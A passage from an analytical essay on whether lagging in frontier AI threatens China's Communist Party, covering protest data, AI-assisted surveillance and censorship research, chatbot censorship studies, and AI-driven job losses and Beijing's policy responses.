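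The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant as a regime ages, which may be too favourable to the party. The people who fought the revolution are dead, and their solidarity may not pass to officials who joined for a career. The sample of twenty cases is also small, and it includes China, one of the long-lived regimes that produced the pattern.

The Soviet Union is the most worrying precedent for Beijing. It too began in revolution, and it survived famine, purges and a world war before collapsing after about 70 years. China's party has now governed for 77 years. In a review of *Revolution and Dictatorship*, the former Canadian official George Anderson notes that Mikhail Gorbachev meant his reforms to fix deep political and economic weaknesses, but they removed what was holding up the party and the Soviet empire.

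This suggests a more plausible version of the strategists' argument, in which falling behind frightens leaders into reforms they can't control. But China's lag is far smaller than the Soviet Union's was, and Xi has repeatedly cited the Soviet collapse as a warning to party officials, so China's leaders are alert to this danger.

### Protest in China and the party's response

Research on an earlier slowdown shows how the party responds when economic trouble causes unrest. *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, published by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, summarises a study by Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li. Chinese exports weakened between 2013 and 2016, and some prefectures, the level of government below the province, suffered much more than others because of the goods they made. Campante and colleagues compared strikes,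 public spending and officials' careers in prefectures with larger and smaller export losses.

A prefecture with a fairly severe loss of exports (one standard deviation, or about $841 per worker) had 16% more strikes than the typical prefecture. Most of the strikes arose from unpaid wages or layoffs. Local governments spent 2% more on public security and 1.7% more on social programmes, and they mentioned "maintaining social stability" more often in their annual reports.

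The central government also moved local leaders. The same loss of exports raised the chance that a prefecture's party secretary would be transferred sideways by 7.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 16.3%. Among secretaries whose prefectures had lost similar amounts of trade, those who saw larger increases in strikes were more likely to be moved. Beijing seems to have judged them on how well they contained the unrest, with some allowance for bad luck. Secretaries under 57, who had more of their careers ahead of them, tried hardest to keep order.

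The slowdown caused unrest, as the strategists would predict, but the unrest led to more policing, more welfare and new local leaders. The study can't show how well these responses would work in a national crisis, because it compares places within China, and Beijing could shift attention and officials to the worst-hit ones. If every prefecture were in trouble at once, there would be less money for each, and people might blame Beijing instead of local officials.

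The *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) provides more recent evidence. Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, compiles it from news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media. It recorded 3,704 acts of dissent in 2024 and 5,343 in 2025, a rise of 44%. The 2025 figure is about 15 a day in a country of 1.4 billion people, though the monitor certainly misses many. The table shows the most recent quarters with a breakdown by group.

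| Quarter | Events | Change from a year earlier | Led by workers | Led by homeowners | Led by rural residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,392 | +45% | 38% | 29% | 15% |
| October–December 2025 | 1,363 | +8% | 54% | 22% | 14% |
| April–June 2026 | 846 | −45% | 24% | 36% | 18% |

The fall in recorded protests in 2026 probably reflects censorship. In February the internet regulator told social media platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the monitor missed half of all protests, the true figure for the second quarter would be about 1,700, slightly above the roughly 1,540 it recorded a year earlier. This correction is crude, because Douyin is only one of the monitor's sources, but it suggests that protest has not declined much.

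Most of the grievances are economic. An editor of the monitor told the BBC in 2024 that these made up at least three in four cases. Workers demand unpaid wages, and homebuyers demand flats that bankrupt developers never finished. More recently, homeowners have accused property managers of charging unreasonable fees or misusing shared maintenance funds. Owners of small businesses held 81 protests in the first half of 2026, the most in any half-year on record, mostly over unpaid bills and high rents at a time of weak sales.

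These protesters usually want something specific from an employer, a company or a local office, and the authorities can often satisfy or arrest them without changing national policy. Few are connected to protesters elsewhere. Homeowners' committees are a partial exception, since the law allows them and they give middle-class residents practice in organising. Freedom House counted a record 18 protests involving these committees in the second quarter, but it reports that officials and property managers often obstruct the committees. Neither the protests nor the committees amount to the organised alternative that Przeworski considers necessary.

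Some protests do grow suddenly, as Kuran describes. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 since 2024 in which harm to a person or an animal brought hundreds of people onto the streets. In August 2025, police in the Sichuan city of Jiangyou broke up a protest over the bullying of a teenage girl. Thousands gathered that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". The authorities ended the protest by force and censored discussion of it. In such cases repression first enlarged the crowd and then dispersed it, and none of the protests became a national movement.

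In November 2022, a fire killed at least ten people during a Covid lockdown. The BBC reported that the lockdown had prevented them from leaving their building. Thousands of people in several cities then protested against the zero-Covid policy, and a few in Shanghai called on Xi and the party to step down. In early December the government abandoned most of its Covid restrictions. The protests may have hastened that decision, but it is hard to say how much, because the virus was already spreading beyond control and the policy was hurting the economy. The party detained some of the protesters, and Xi, who had begun a third term as its leader in October, stayed in power.

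Beijing could remove the main grievance of 2022 by lifting the lockdowns, but it can't end a lag in AI by decree, so any resentment over the lag might last longer. Still, the lockdowns confined people to their homes and gave strangers across the country the same complaint at the same time, whereas a lag in AI would mean slightly smaller pay rises for most households, which they might not notice.

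## Surveillance and censorship without the best models

Discontent threatens the party mainly when unhappy people find one another and act together. The party uses surveillance and censorship to prevent that, and people who think it can safely trail in frontier AI argue that neither requires the best models. The evidence largely supports them, with computer security as the main exception.

### Facial recognition and local unrest

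The strongest evidence that AI helps the party control people comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper examines whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest, whether the technology reduces later unrest, and whether the contracts help the companies that win them.

The researchers took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports worldwide. The episodes include protests, demands and threats, such as boycott threats. They also searched 2,997,105 government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

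When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), security agencies' purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as rapid economic change, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule this out, because thunder can affect whether a crowd gathers but gives the police no direct reason to order software. Since thunder makes little difference when nobody has a reason to protest, they combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. An algorithm then picked the combinations that best predicted local unrest. When they used only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the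 effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. A storm might also change purchases by damaging the local economy, but the result held after they controlled for local GDP and government revenue.

Testing whether the technology works is harder, because police buy the most where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues asked whether the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest in places that already had more facial recognition. In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition, a one-standard-deviation rise in weather-predicted unrest raised actual unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. One more standard deviation of facial recognition reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter. Where police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition that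 hospitals, schools and banks had bought made no detectable difference either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its margin of error stretches from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

The contracts also helped the companies. In the two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five were for commercial customers. These companies were three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contracts in similar places came from other public bodies. Access to police data and steady revenue probably both helped. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, which supports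 Lind's view that authoritarian China can innovate. But they acknowledge that most of the new products were small improvements, and they couldn't tell whether facial recognition drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

The study offers little evidence about a national crisis. It left out the few national-level events, and its data end before the protests of November 2022, which spread to several cities despite years of spending on surveillance. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

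The study also doesn't show how well the police would manage with second-rate technology. Chinese companies held the top four places in an American government ranking of facial-recognition algorithms that the study cites, so the police were buying some of the best systems in the world. But they already own those systems and would keep them even if China lagged in general-purpose models.

### More arrests, less welfare

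Much of China's digital surveillance is older and simpler than facial recognition. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) examines the Golden Shield Project, a police system that the central government began funding in 2001. Its first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations, and added software that searched online posts for keywords. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A second phase added street cameras.

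Xu argues that such systems lead a government to keep order more by detaining opponents and less by spending on the public. People who hate the government hide it, so the police don't know whom to watch. Suppose a county has 1,000 unhappy residents, of whom only ten would ever start a protest. If the police can't identify the ten, the county has to spend enough on clinics and pensions to keep the other 990 from joining them. If the police can identify the ten with databases and cameras, detaining them is cheaper. In Kuran's terms, surveillance lets the police find the people with the lowest thresholds for protest.

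To test this, Xu compared counties in about 40 prefectures that had finished the first phase by 2005 with counties elsewhere. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 3.6 to 11.6% more in the early group, depending on the method, while spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly. The shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security, so security spending could not account for all of it.

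The street cameras led to more arrests. For every ten counties that received them early, there was about one additional political prisoner a year, compared with an average of 1.3.

These results have weaknesses. Xu identified the 40 prefectures from a police ministry list of prefectures praised for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually keen to begin with. The spending data also end in 2007. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017, and Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents or that people had learned to hide from the cameras.

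If Xu is right, surveillance weakens the last step in the strategists' argument, because a slowdown that leaves less money for welfare is less dangerous to a government that can find the few people likely to organise a protest. Xu adds that a government that stops protests early needs the army less, which lowers the risk of a coup. Relying on surveillance rather than welfare could still make the party less popular, since Cunningham and colleagues found that people were more satisfied where local governments spent more on services. The tools in Xu's study date from 2003 to 2012, long before today's language models.

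Surveillance also works by putting people off politics. In later experiments, which Rutgers (2022) summarises, Xu found that digital monitoring and human agents both deter political participation. Xu expects the state to be able to expand digital monitoring without much resistance because it intrudes less on people's lives. But the deterrent may wear off. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that monitoring makes people follow rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying.

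### Sixteen million informants

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks outsiders overrate the technology. *The Sentinel State* (Pei, 2023) describes Chinese surveillance as above all labour-intensive. In an interview with the American radio station WBUR (2024), Pei discussed a network of 16 million citizen informants, more than 1% of the population.

China's professional security agencies are small relative to its population when compared with East Germany's. Minxin Pei told The Diplomat (2024) that China has about two million uniformed police and probably around 100,000 officers in the police ministry's domestic security branch. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,000 full-time officers, or 0.6% of the population. The same share of China's population would be 8.4 million.

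The party manages with fewer professionals by spreading surveillance work among local officials and informants. In China Leadership Monitor, Pei explains that they keep track of "Key Individuals", who include repeat petitioners, members of banned religious groups, former soldiers and ethnic minorities. Technology helps, but a neighbour can notice things that phone tracking misses, such as someone leaving home without their phone.

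Pei told China Media Project that surveillance works best when it combines people and technology. During the pandemic, the government tracked phones with help from Alibaba and Tencent. It also relied on "grid management", which divides neighbourhoods into small areas and assigns someone to watch each one.

Beraja and colleagues found some evidence that AI replaces labour. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But this evidence is about police recruits, not the informants and local officials at the centre of Pei's account. If Pei is right, trailing in AI matters even less to the party's control, because foreign models can't make Chinese informants less useful.

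A lag in frontier AI could still weaken surveillance by slowing the economy that pays for the people who carry it out. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment by the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion yuan. Law expects the cost to become harder to bear as growth slows.

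An AI lag would add little to that strain. Spending in 2019 was about 1.35% of China's GDP of roughly 99 trillion yuan. Even if the lag widened every year, output after ten years would be nearly 5% lower than without the lag, and the same spending would take about 1.42% of GDP.

### How AI filters speech

Chinese internet companies once relied mainly on human reviewers to remove forbidden posts. As the number of users passed a billion, platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI systems that scan text, images and video in real time. Law gives an example from September 2025, when microphones at a military parade picked up Xi and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality. The message stayed visible on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

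Human reviewers still decide the unclear cases. Law blames this on what scholars call the authoritarian data problem. A filter learns from examples of forbidden speech, but people in a repressive country censor themselves or write in code, so it has fewer clear examples. In 2022, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no words for a filter to recognise. Developers can add posts from foreign platforms, but this helps only partly, because Chinese people on X write about politics differently from people on Weibo.

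Law's essay covers AI filters in general, not large language models. These models should ease the data problem, since they can often work out a new pun from its context. A stronger model will probably catch more puns, though no model, including the best American one, can reliably recognise a code that a group of friends has just agreed on. But the party kept control with filters far cruder than today's open Chinese models.

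The government wants to use AI for much more than filtering. The AI Plus programme includes public safety, law enforcement and internet governance, according to *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026). The table gives a rough judgement of how much a lag of several months would hinder the main tasks.

| Task | What it needs | Likely harm from the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a known person's travel and hotel stays | Databases and identity scanners from the 2000s | None |
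| Recognising faces in a crowd | Facial recognition from the 2010s | Very little |
| Blocking known phrases and images | Keyword lists and small AI filters | None |
| Understanding new puns and irony | Language models, including open ones, and human reviewers | A few more missed posts |
| Searching and summarising police files | Language models, including open ones | Slower work and more errors |
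| Keeping Chinese chatbots on the party line | Control over how companies train and release them | Very little |
| Finding software flaws before attackers do | The most capable models available | Possibly serious |

A shortage of chips could limit these uses even where older models are good enough. A rough calculation suggests that censorship, at least, needs few chips. Suppose people send ten billion messages a day, each about 100 tokens (word fragments) long, for a total of a trillion tokens. A language model performs about two operations per token for each of its parameters (adjustable numbers), so a small model with eight billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. A chip that performs 100 trillion useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's A100 from 2020, could process 6,250 tokens a second, or about 540 million a day. Processing all the messages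 would take roughly 1,850 such chips.

A model that needs 50 times as much computing power would take more than 90,000 chips to screen every message. But a platform could send it only the 1% of messages that the small model flagged as suspicious, which would take about 930 more chips. China's large internet companies own far more chips than that, so export controls are likely to limit ordinary businesses' use of AI long before they limit censorship.

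### What censorship costs Chinese chatbots

Chatbots give the party a new problem because they generate their own answers. Companies must pass a government security review and register a public AI service before launching it. The review hasn't kept companies out of the market. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia.

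In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured how these controls affect the answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese, including DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, and the others included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 2. The questions covered human rights cases, subjects of blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media.

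CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused to answer 30 to 60% of the time and the Western ones no more than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin mattered more than the language of the question.

The differences were smaller for less sensitive questions, which suggests that censorship mainly degrades answers on a narrow range of subjects. If 1% of a chatbot's questions were politically sensitive (an invented figure) and it refused 45% of those, users would lose fewer than one answer in 200. Historians, journalists and lawyers would lose more. But the study did not test coding or mathematics, so it can't show whether political training makes a model worse at other work.

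Pan and Xu also caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the differences. Companies may train on different text or censor more than the rules require. Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, and several of the models they tested are now obsolete.

The party's control over Chinese-language text may influence even models it doesn't regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. These results suggest that the party can shape much of what chatbots tell people in China, whereas the AI researcher Cameron Berg has argued that chatbots will subvert the party's ideology.

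### Chen Yixin's warning

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and China's top intelligence official, is less relaxed about AI. In September 2026 he published an article on its dangers in the internet regulator's magazine. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes it as one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet. Chen wrote that hostile use of AI directly threatens China's political, institutional and ideological security. He feared that "hostile forces" would use fake videos, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society.

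According to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, not as sources of political rumours. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.

The danger from rumours depends little on whether China trails in AI. Anyone can download an open model, often a Chinese one, and produce thousands of posts, so the party would face this problem even if China led in AI. The best models might write more convincing posts, but whoever spread them would still have to get them past Chinese censors.

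Hacking is different because a lag gives attackers a head start. If American models could find a certain kind of software flaw in January and Chinese models couldn't until July, an attacker with the American models would have six months to exploit flaws that Chinese defenders had no comparable tool to find. The American and British tests of Kimi K3 found that the gap in hacking ability is already wide.

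The party's surveillance makes such attacks more damaging because it gathers so much sensitive information in police databases. A breach could expose informants' names, and disabling the censors' filters during a protest could help the protest spread. Self-reliance may add to the risk. Chinese users benefit when American companies fix widely used software, but software used only in China gets less of this outside help.

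Chinese users can sometimes get around the lag by using American models. Martin describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for software flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

Even a serious breach might not weaken the party's rule. The party could blame a foreign government, and in Yue's surveys, general support for the Chinese government did not change during two earlier confrontations with foreign powers.

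A lag could also tempt more people to use foreign AI, which the party can't control as easily. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's complaint that some people in China already send sensitive information abroad by entering it into foreign AI products. Chen didn't say how many people do this, but he said China has more than 500 million AI users in total.

Chen's proposals include a platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, new laws and more research into chips and software. Only the research would do much to shorten the lag. The other measures would tighten the state's control over AI inside China. They could also give Chen's ministry more influence, so he has a reason to stress the danger.

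## When AI adoption itself threatens the party

Some economists and journalists, unlike the strategists, think that adopting AI quickly is at least as dangerous for the party as trailing the United States. If AI removed jobs faster than the economy created new ones, the party might lose more support than it would by falling behind.

The Economist (2026) argued in August that adopting AI could itself threaten the party, in the leading article *Why AI is a risk to Communist China*. Stenlund (2026) summarises the argument for Swedish readers in *AI kan hota Kinas kommunistparti*. AI is already spreading through Chinese logistics, entertainment and manufacturing. Freight companies need fewer truck drivers, and the authorities have urged local governments and state firms to put thousands of humanoid robots to work by the end of the year. China's workforce is shrinking, so it can absorb some automation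 without harm, but not if AI removes jobs faster than ageing removes workers. The Economist thinks China may be especially vulnerable because an authoritarian government can push a technology through the economy quickly but depends on social stability for its legitimacy.

This argument has some merit. In a democracy, people who lose their jobs can vote out the government without changing the political system. Chinese workers can't, so they can only direct their anger at employers, local officials or the party. But like anger about slow growth, anger about jobs would threaten the party's monopoly on power only if people could organise or if the leadership split.

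### How job losses could feed on themselves

Weak demand and falling returns on new investment have left Chinese firms with thin profit margins, giving them a pressing reason to cut costs by replacing workers with AI. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) surveys what Chinese economists fear will happen next. Workers who lose their jobs or take pay cuts spend less, so firms sell less, cut prices to keep their customers, and look for more workers to replace. The economists disagree about whether AI will create enough jobs in the long run, but Farquharson finds them almost unanimous that in the near term it will hurt employment and incomes and weaken demand further.

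The damage depends on how much firms cut wages when they lose sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI lets firms cut their wage bill by 100 yuan, and the affected workers spend 70 yuan less. If firms cut wages by 0.5 yuan for every yuan of lost sales, they cut another 35 yuan, workers spend another 24.5 yuan less, and so on. Each round of cuts is 35% as large as the one before, so wages fall by a total of 100 ÷ (1 − 0.35), or about 154 yuan. If AI makes workers easier to replace, firms might cut 0.9 yuan of wages for every yuan of lost sales. Each round would then be 63% as large as the one before, and wages would fall by a total of about 270 yuan.

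Even in the second case, the losses eventually stop. The calculation also omits what firms do with the money they save. If they invest it, or cut prices enough for customers to buy more, some of the demand comes back. That is less likely in China today, where fixed investment is falling. Falling prices also make China's large debts harder to repay. Guo and Xu describe a vicious cycle of weak demand, overcapacity and deflation that began before AI could have contributed much, so AI would be worsening an existing problem.

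The spiral is still a forecast. Prices have stopped falling, though mainly because of higher costs, and strong exports give factories customers whose incomes don't depend on Chinese wages. The government could also interrupt the spiral by giving households money to spend.

Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, worries about a more lasting version. *The Economic Singularity* (Zhou, 2026) presents Cai's argument in English. The "economic singularity" is a threshold beyond which technology disrupts employment so badly that it holds back growth. Cai cites American research showing that well-qualified workers who lose their jobs suffer large, lasting losses of income. If workers bear the costs of a technology without sharing its benefits, the result is an "Engels' pause", named after a period in industrialising Britain when output grew but wages barely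 did.

Cai estimates job destruction by subtracting the net rise in urban employment from the official number of new urban jobs. China's labour ministry counted 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025. If urban employment had hypothetically risen by four million that year, about 8.7 million jobs would have disappeared. Cai finds that job creation has been fairly stable for about a decade, while job destruction has increased. The estimate includes jobs lost for any reason, including the property slump, so it can't be used to tell how many were lost to AI. Cai sees no significant AI shock to Chinese employment so far.

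### Who is struggling to find work

Unemployment is concentrated among the young. The table combines official urban rates for August, from Cheng's *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (2026), with those for October, from TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). The age-group rates exclude students.

| Age | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 18.9% | 17.2% |
| 25–29 | 7.5% | 7.3% |
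| 30–59 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| All ages | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The August figure for the youngest group matches the highest since China adopted its current method. The rate usually peaks in August because new graduates are looking for work. Universities were producing about 12 million graduates a year before 2026, and in 2026 the Huanqiu news site reported another record.

AI's effect is hard to see in these numbers. Lawfare notes that youth unemployment was also 18.9% in August 2025, so it was no higher after a year in which AI spread quickly. Average urban unemployment over the first ten months of 2026 was 5.2%, the same as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). Weak hiring by private firms and the property slump can explain much of the trouble young people face.

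However, unemployment rates may not reflect a decline in job quality. A graduate who wanted an office job but delivers meals counts as employed. According to Stenlund, more than 300 million people work in the gig economy, though this figure probably includes many kinds of casual work besides driving and delivery. Some economists in Farquharson's survey see gig work as a safety net until new jobs appear, while others fear a slide into lower-paid, less productive work. Gig work may not remain a safety net, since Fortune (2026) reports that delivery robots are gaining ground across the country.

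Fortune also describes the clearest case of displacement so far, in China's large short-drama industry, which makes series of brief episodes that people watch on their phones. The number of these dramas filmed with live actors fell by about 75% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, as producers turned to AI. Programmers and designers face similar competition, because people without special training can now use AI to do part of their work.

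Most Chinese workers are less exposed to AI for now. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that about 72% do jobs that require physical presence or manual skill, compared with 47% in the United States. Young people hoping to start office careers are the main exception. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University reviewed research on AI and inequality in August. They want economists to study how reorganised firms treat young and entry-level workers, and to measure better how much firms use AI. Until that research is done, nobody can say how many graduates are jobless because of AI.

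Surveys suggest that the public isn't very alarmed. More than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45% of Americans, according to figures quoted in *Boarding China's Last Bus* (Qian, 2026). Qian doubts that this is simple enthusiasm. After state firms laid off tens of millions of workers in the late 1990s, Qian argues, people learned to treat such upheavals as inevitable and adapt to them, so optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A 2025 People's Daily survey cited by ChinaTalk found that about 72% of young people were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology". But the question combined two worries, so someone concerned only about finding a good job would also have agreed.

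The layoffs of the 1990s also show that mass unemployment does not necessarily bring the party down. Many laid-off workers protested, but the party kept its monopoly on power. At the time, though, private firms and exporters were expanding fast and hired many of the people who needed work. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would be looking for new ones in a much slower economy.

### Prudence and court rulings

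Beijing began worrying about AI and jobs well before unemployment figures gave it reason to. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* traces the change to a public outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan, which convinced officials that job losses, and people's fear of them, were serious. Anger over working conditions had influenced policy before. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes a 2020 magazine investigation into delivery drivers' lives that caused so much outrage that state media took up the criticism.

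The main response came on 23 October 2026, when the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment. It told local governments to "exercise prudence" over how widely, intensively and quickly they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson says that earlier documents had discussed the risk to jobs, but that no body this senior had called so clearly for slower adoption.

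Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the State Council wants AI to go first to industries that are short of workers or have dangerous conditions. The council also encourages companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale and to help them move to other roles. Workers who lose their jobs should get career advice, training and prompt payment of any unemployment insurance they are owed. The government also plans to assess the employment risks of AI projects and monitor the labour market for early signs of trouble, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

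Local officials now have conflicting instructions. AI Plus sets numerical targets for AI adoption, while the request for prudence seems to have none. An official who wants a promotion can more easily prove that firms are using AI than that layoffs were avoided. More than 30% of larger manufacturers had already adopted AI by the end of 2025. Unless Beijing starts punishing officials for AI layoffs, as it already transfers those who fail to contain strikes, the guidelines will probably slow adoption only where workers have begun to complain.

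Courts have given some workers stronger protection. A court in Hangzhou ordered a company to pay 260,000 yuan to an employee it had dismissed after AI took over his work, and courts in Guangzhou and Beijing have ruled similarly, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*. The courts reasoned that adopting AI is the company's own choice, not an outside event that forces it to act.

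These rulings help people who already have permanent jobs, but not gig workers or graduates whom companies never hire because AI does the junior work. They may even hurt graduates, since firms that expect trouble dismissing people have a reason to hire fewer. Pak (2026) reports in *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* that workers remain vulnerable because China's top leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish.

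### Paying for retraining and welfare

State media emphasise retraining people for new jobs more than protecting the jobs they have. The government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025 and aimed for over 10 million in 2026. It is less clear what people should train for. Beijing promotes work such as labelling data for AI models, but Farquharson found social media users complaining of low pay, repetitive tasks and certificates that employers ignore. Cai thinks the problem starts at school, because Chinese education concentrates on the kinds of reasoning and analysis where AI has the advantage.

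New occupations created by AI can quickly disappoint, as happened with short dramas. The state gave grants to AI video makers and promoted the industry as a source of jobs. There were soon too many AI dramas, audiences turned against them, and the authorities began supporting human actors again. Demand for AI engineers is strong, but few truck drivers or shop assistants can become engineers.

Welfare could support people who don't find new work. If AI displaced ten million workers and each received 2,000 yuan a month for a year (these numbers are invented), the cost would be 240 billion yuan, or less than 0.2% of an annual GDP of about 145 trillion. That is under a fifth of what China spent on "stability maintenance" in 2019, by the Taiwanese estimate that Law cites. Giving 300 million gig workers the same monthly payment would cost 7.2 trillion yuan a year, or about 5% of GDP. China as a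 whole can therefore afford to cushion a limited shock, but supporting everyone in insecure work would require a large change in taxes or spending.

It is harder to say who would pay. Many local governments are already short of money. Social insurance depends on contributions from workers and employers, which fall when people lose regular jobs. Most of the proposals Farquharson describes rely on value-added tax, already a mainstay of Chinese public finance, but it brings in less when people buy less, and raising it would discourage spending further. Economists have also discussed a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI, but they worry that it would deter firms from modernising. Another idea is for the state, employers and workers to pay into "skills accounts" that fund retraining.

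Politics is also an obstacle, as Stenlund notes that Xi has opposed extensive welfare benefits. One economist in Farquharson's survey warns that gradual reform of social security could take ten to 20 years, by which time deflation might have become entrenched. A frightened leadership could move faster. The party dropped zero-Covid within weeks, and sending people money is administratively simpler than building a pension system. The party's reluctance to send money before a crisis makes a crisis more likely, but it is weak evidence of how the party would behave once one began.

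### Whether ageing makes automation welcome

China's leaders see AI partly as a way to keep output growing as the workforce shrinks, and the October guidelines therefore call for sending AI first to industries that lack workers. *China's Population Crisis and the AI Jobs Shock* (Sarin, 2026) cites a United Nations projection that China will lose 786 million people between 2024 and 2100, or about ten million a year on average.

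This answer is good for the long run, and for factories, farms and care homes, but much weaker for the next few years. The United Nations figure covers the whole population over three-quarters of a century, so it is little help in estimating how many workers China will lack in 2028. The people who are retiring also do different work from the people AI displaces. A language model can't replace a retiring bricklayer, and an accounting graduate doesn't want the job. With 17.2% of the youngest workers unemployed, China already has too few openings for its graduates.

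Ageing also affects demand. Some of the economists Farquharson surveys expect it to encourage automation but limit spending on services, the sector most likely to hire workers displaced by automation. Robots can make up for a shortage of workers without restoring that spending.

### Would a lag spare China the disruption?

A steady lag would only postpone job losses, just as it only postpones growth. Suppose AI removes 1% of a country's jobs each year (an invented figure). With a nine-month lag, China's total losses at any moment would be 0.75 percentage points lower than at the frontier, but it would still lose 1% of its jobs a year. Beijing would have nine more months to prepare. If the lag widened by three months every year, annual job losses would fall by a quarter, to 0.75%. China's growth from AI would also fall by a quarter, or about 0.4 percentage points in the generous case.

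Those two effects are similar in size, but workers would feel them very differently. Among 1,000 workers on equal pay, a 0.4% loss of income adds up to four workers' pay, but each worker loses only 0.4%. Saving 0.25% of jobs keeps two or three people from losing everything they earn. People whose own incomes collapse are more likely to blame the government, and they have less to lose by protesting. A widening lag might therefore spare the party more anger than it caused. The comparison somewhat overstates this benefit because it leaves out the jobs that a slower economy fails to create.

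Trailing in frontier AI may not prevent many layoffs. Producers stopped hiring actors for short dramas while Chinese models trailed the frontier, because the models only had to be good enough for a phone screen. Much customer service, translation and routine programming doesn't require the best models either. Better models would matter more for scientific research and difficult engineering, where they could create new products and raise incomes. If China trailed, it could therefore suffer most of the job losses that frontier models would cause, while the largest gains went abroad.

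The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call tools that displace workers without saving much money "so-so" technologies. If a worker costs 100 yuan a day and an AI system does the same job for 95, the firm replaces the worker and saves five yuan. A better system that costs 40 yuan displaces the same worker but saves 60, which the firm can use to cut prices or expand. China's chip shortage could leave it with more so-so systems, because scarce computing power makes AI more expensive to run. If the shortage pushed the cost above 100 yuan, however, the firm would keep the worker, so a tight enough limit on chips would protect Chinese workers from AI while also depriving China of its benefits.

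Falling behind could also eliminate jobs in China's export industries, but the risk is small for now because a lead of several months in language models does little to make foreign cars or batteries cheaper.

The party would also find it harder to escape blame for harm caused by AI adoption than for falling behind in AI, which it can attribute to American chip controls. Beijing tells firms and local governments to use more AI, and a worker who loses a job to a Chinese model has no foreign government to blame. There is no sign yet that such workers are driving protest in China, where most disputes still concern unpaid wages and housing.

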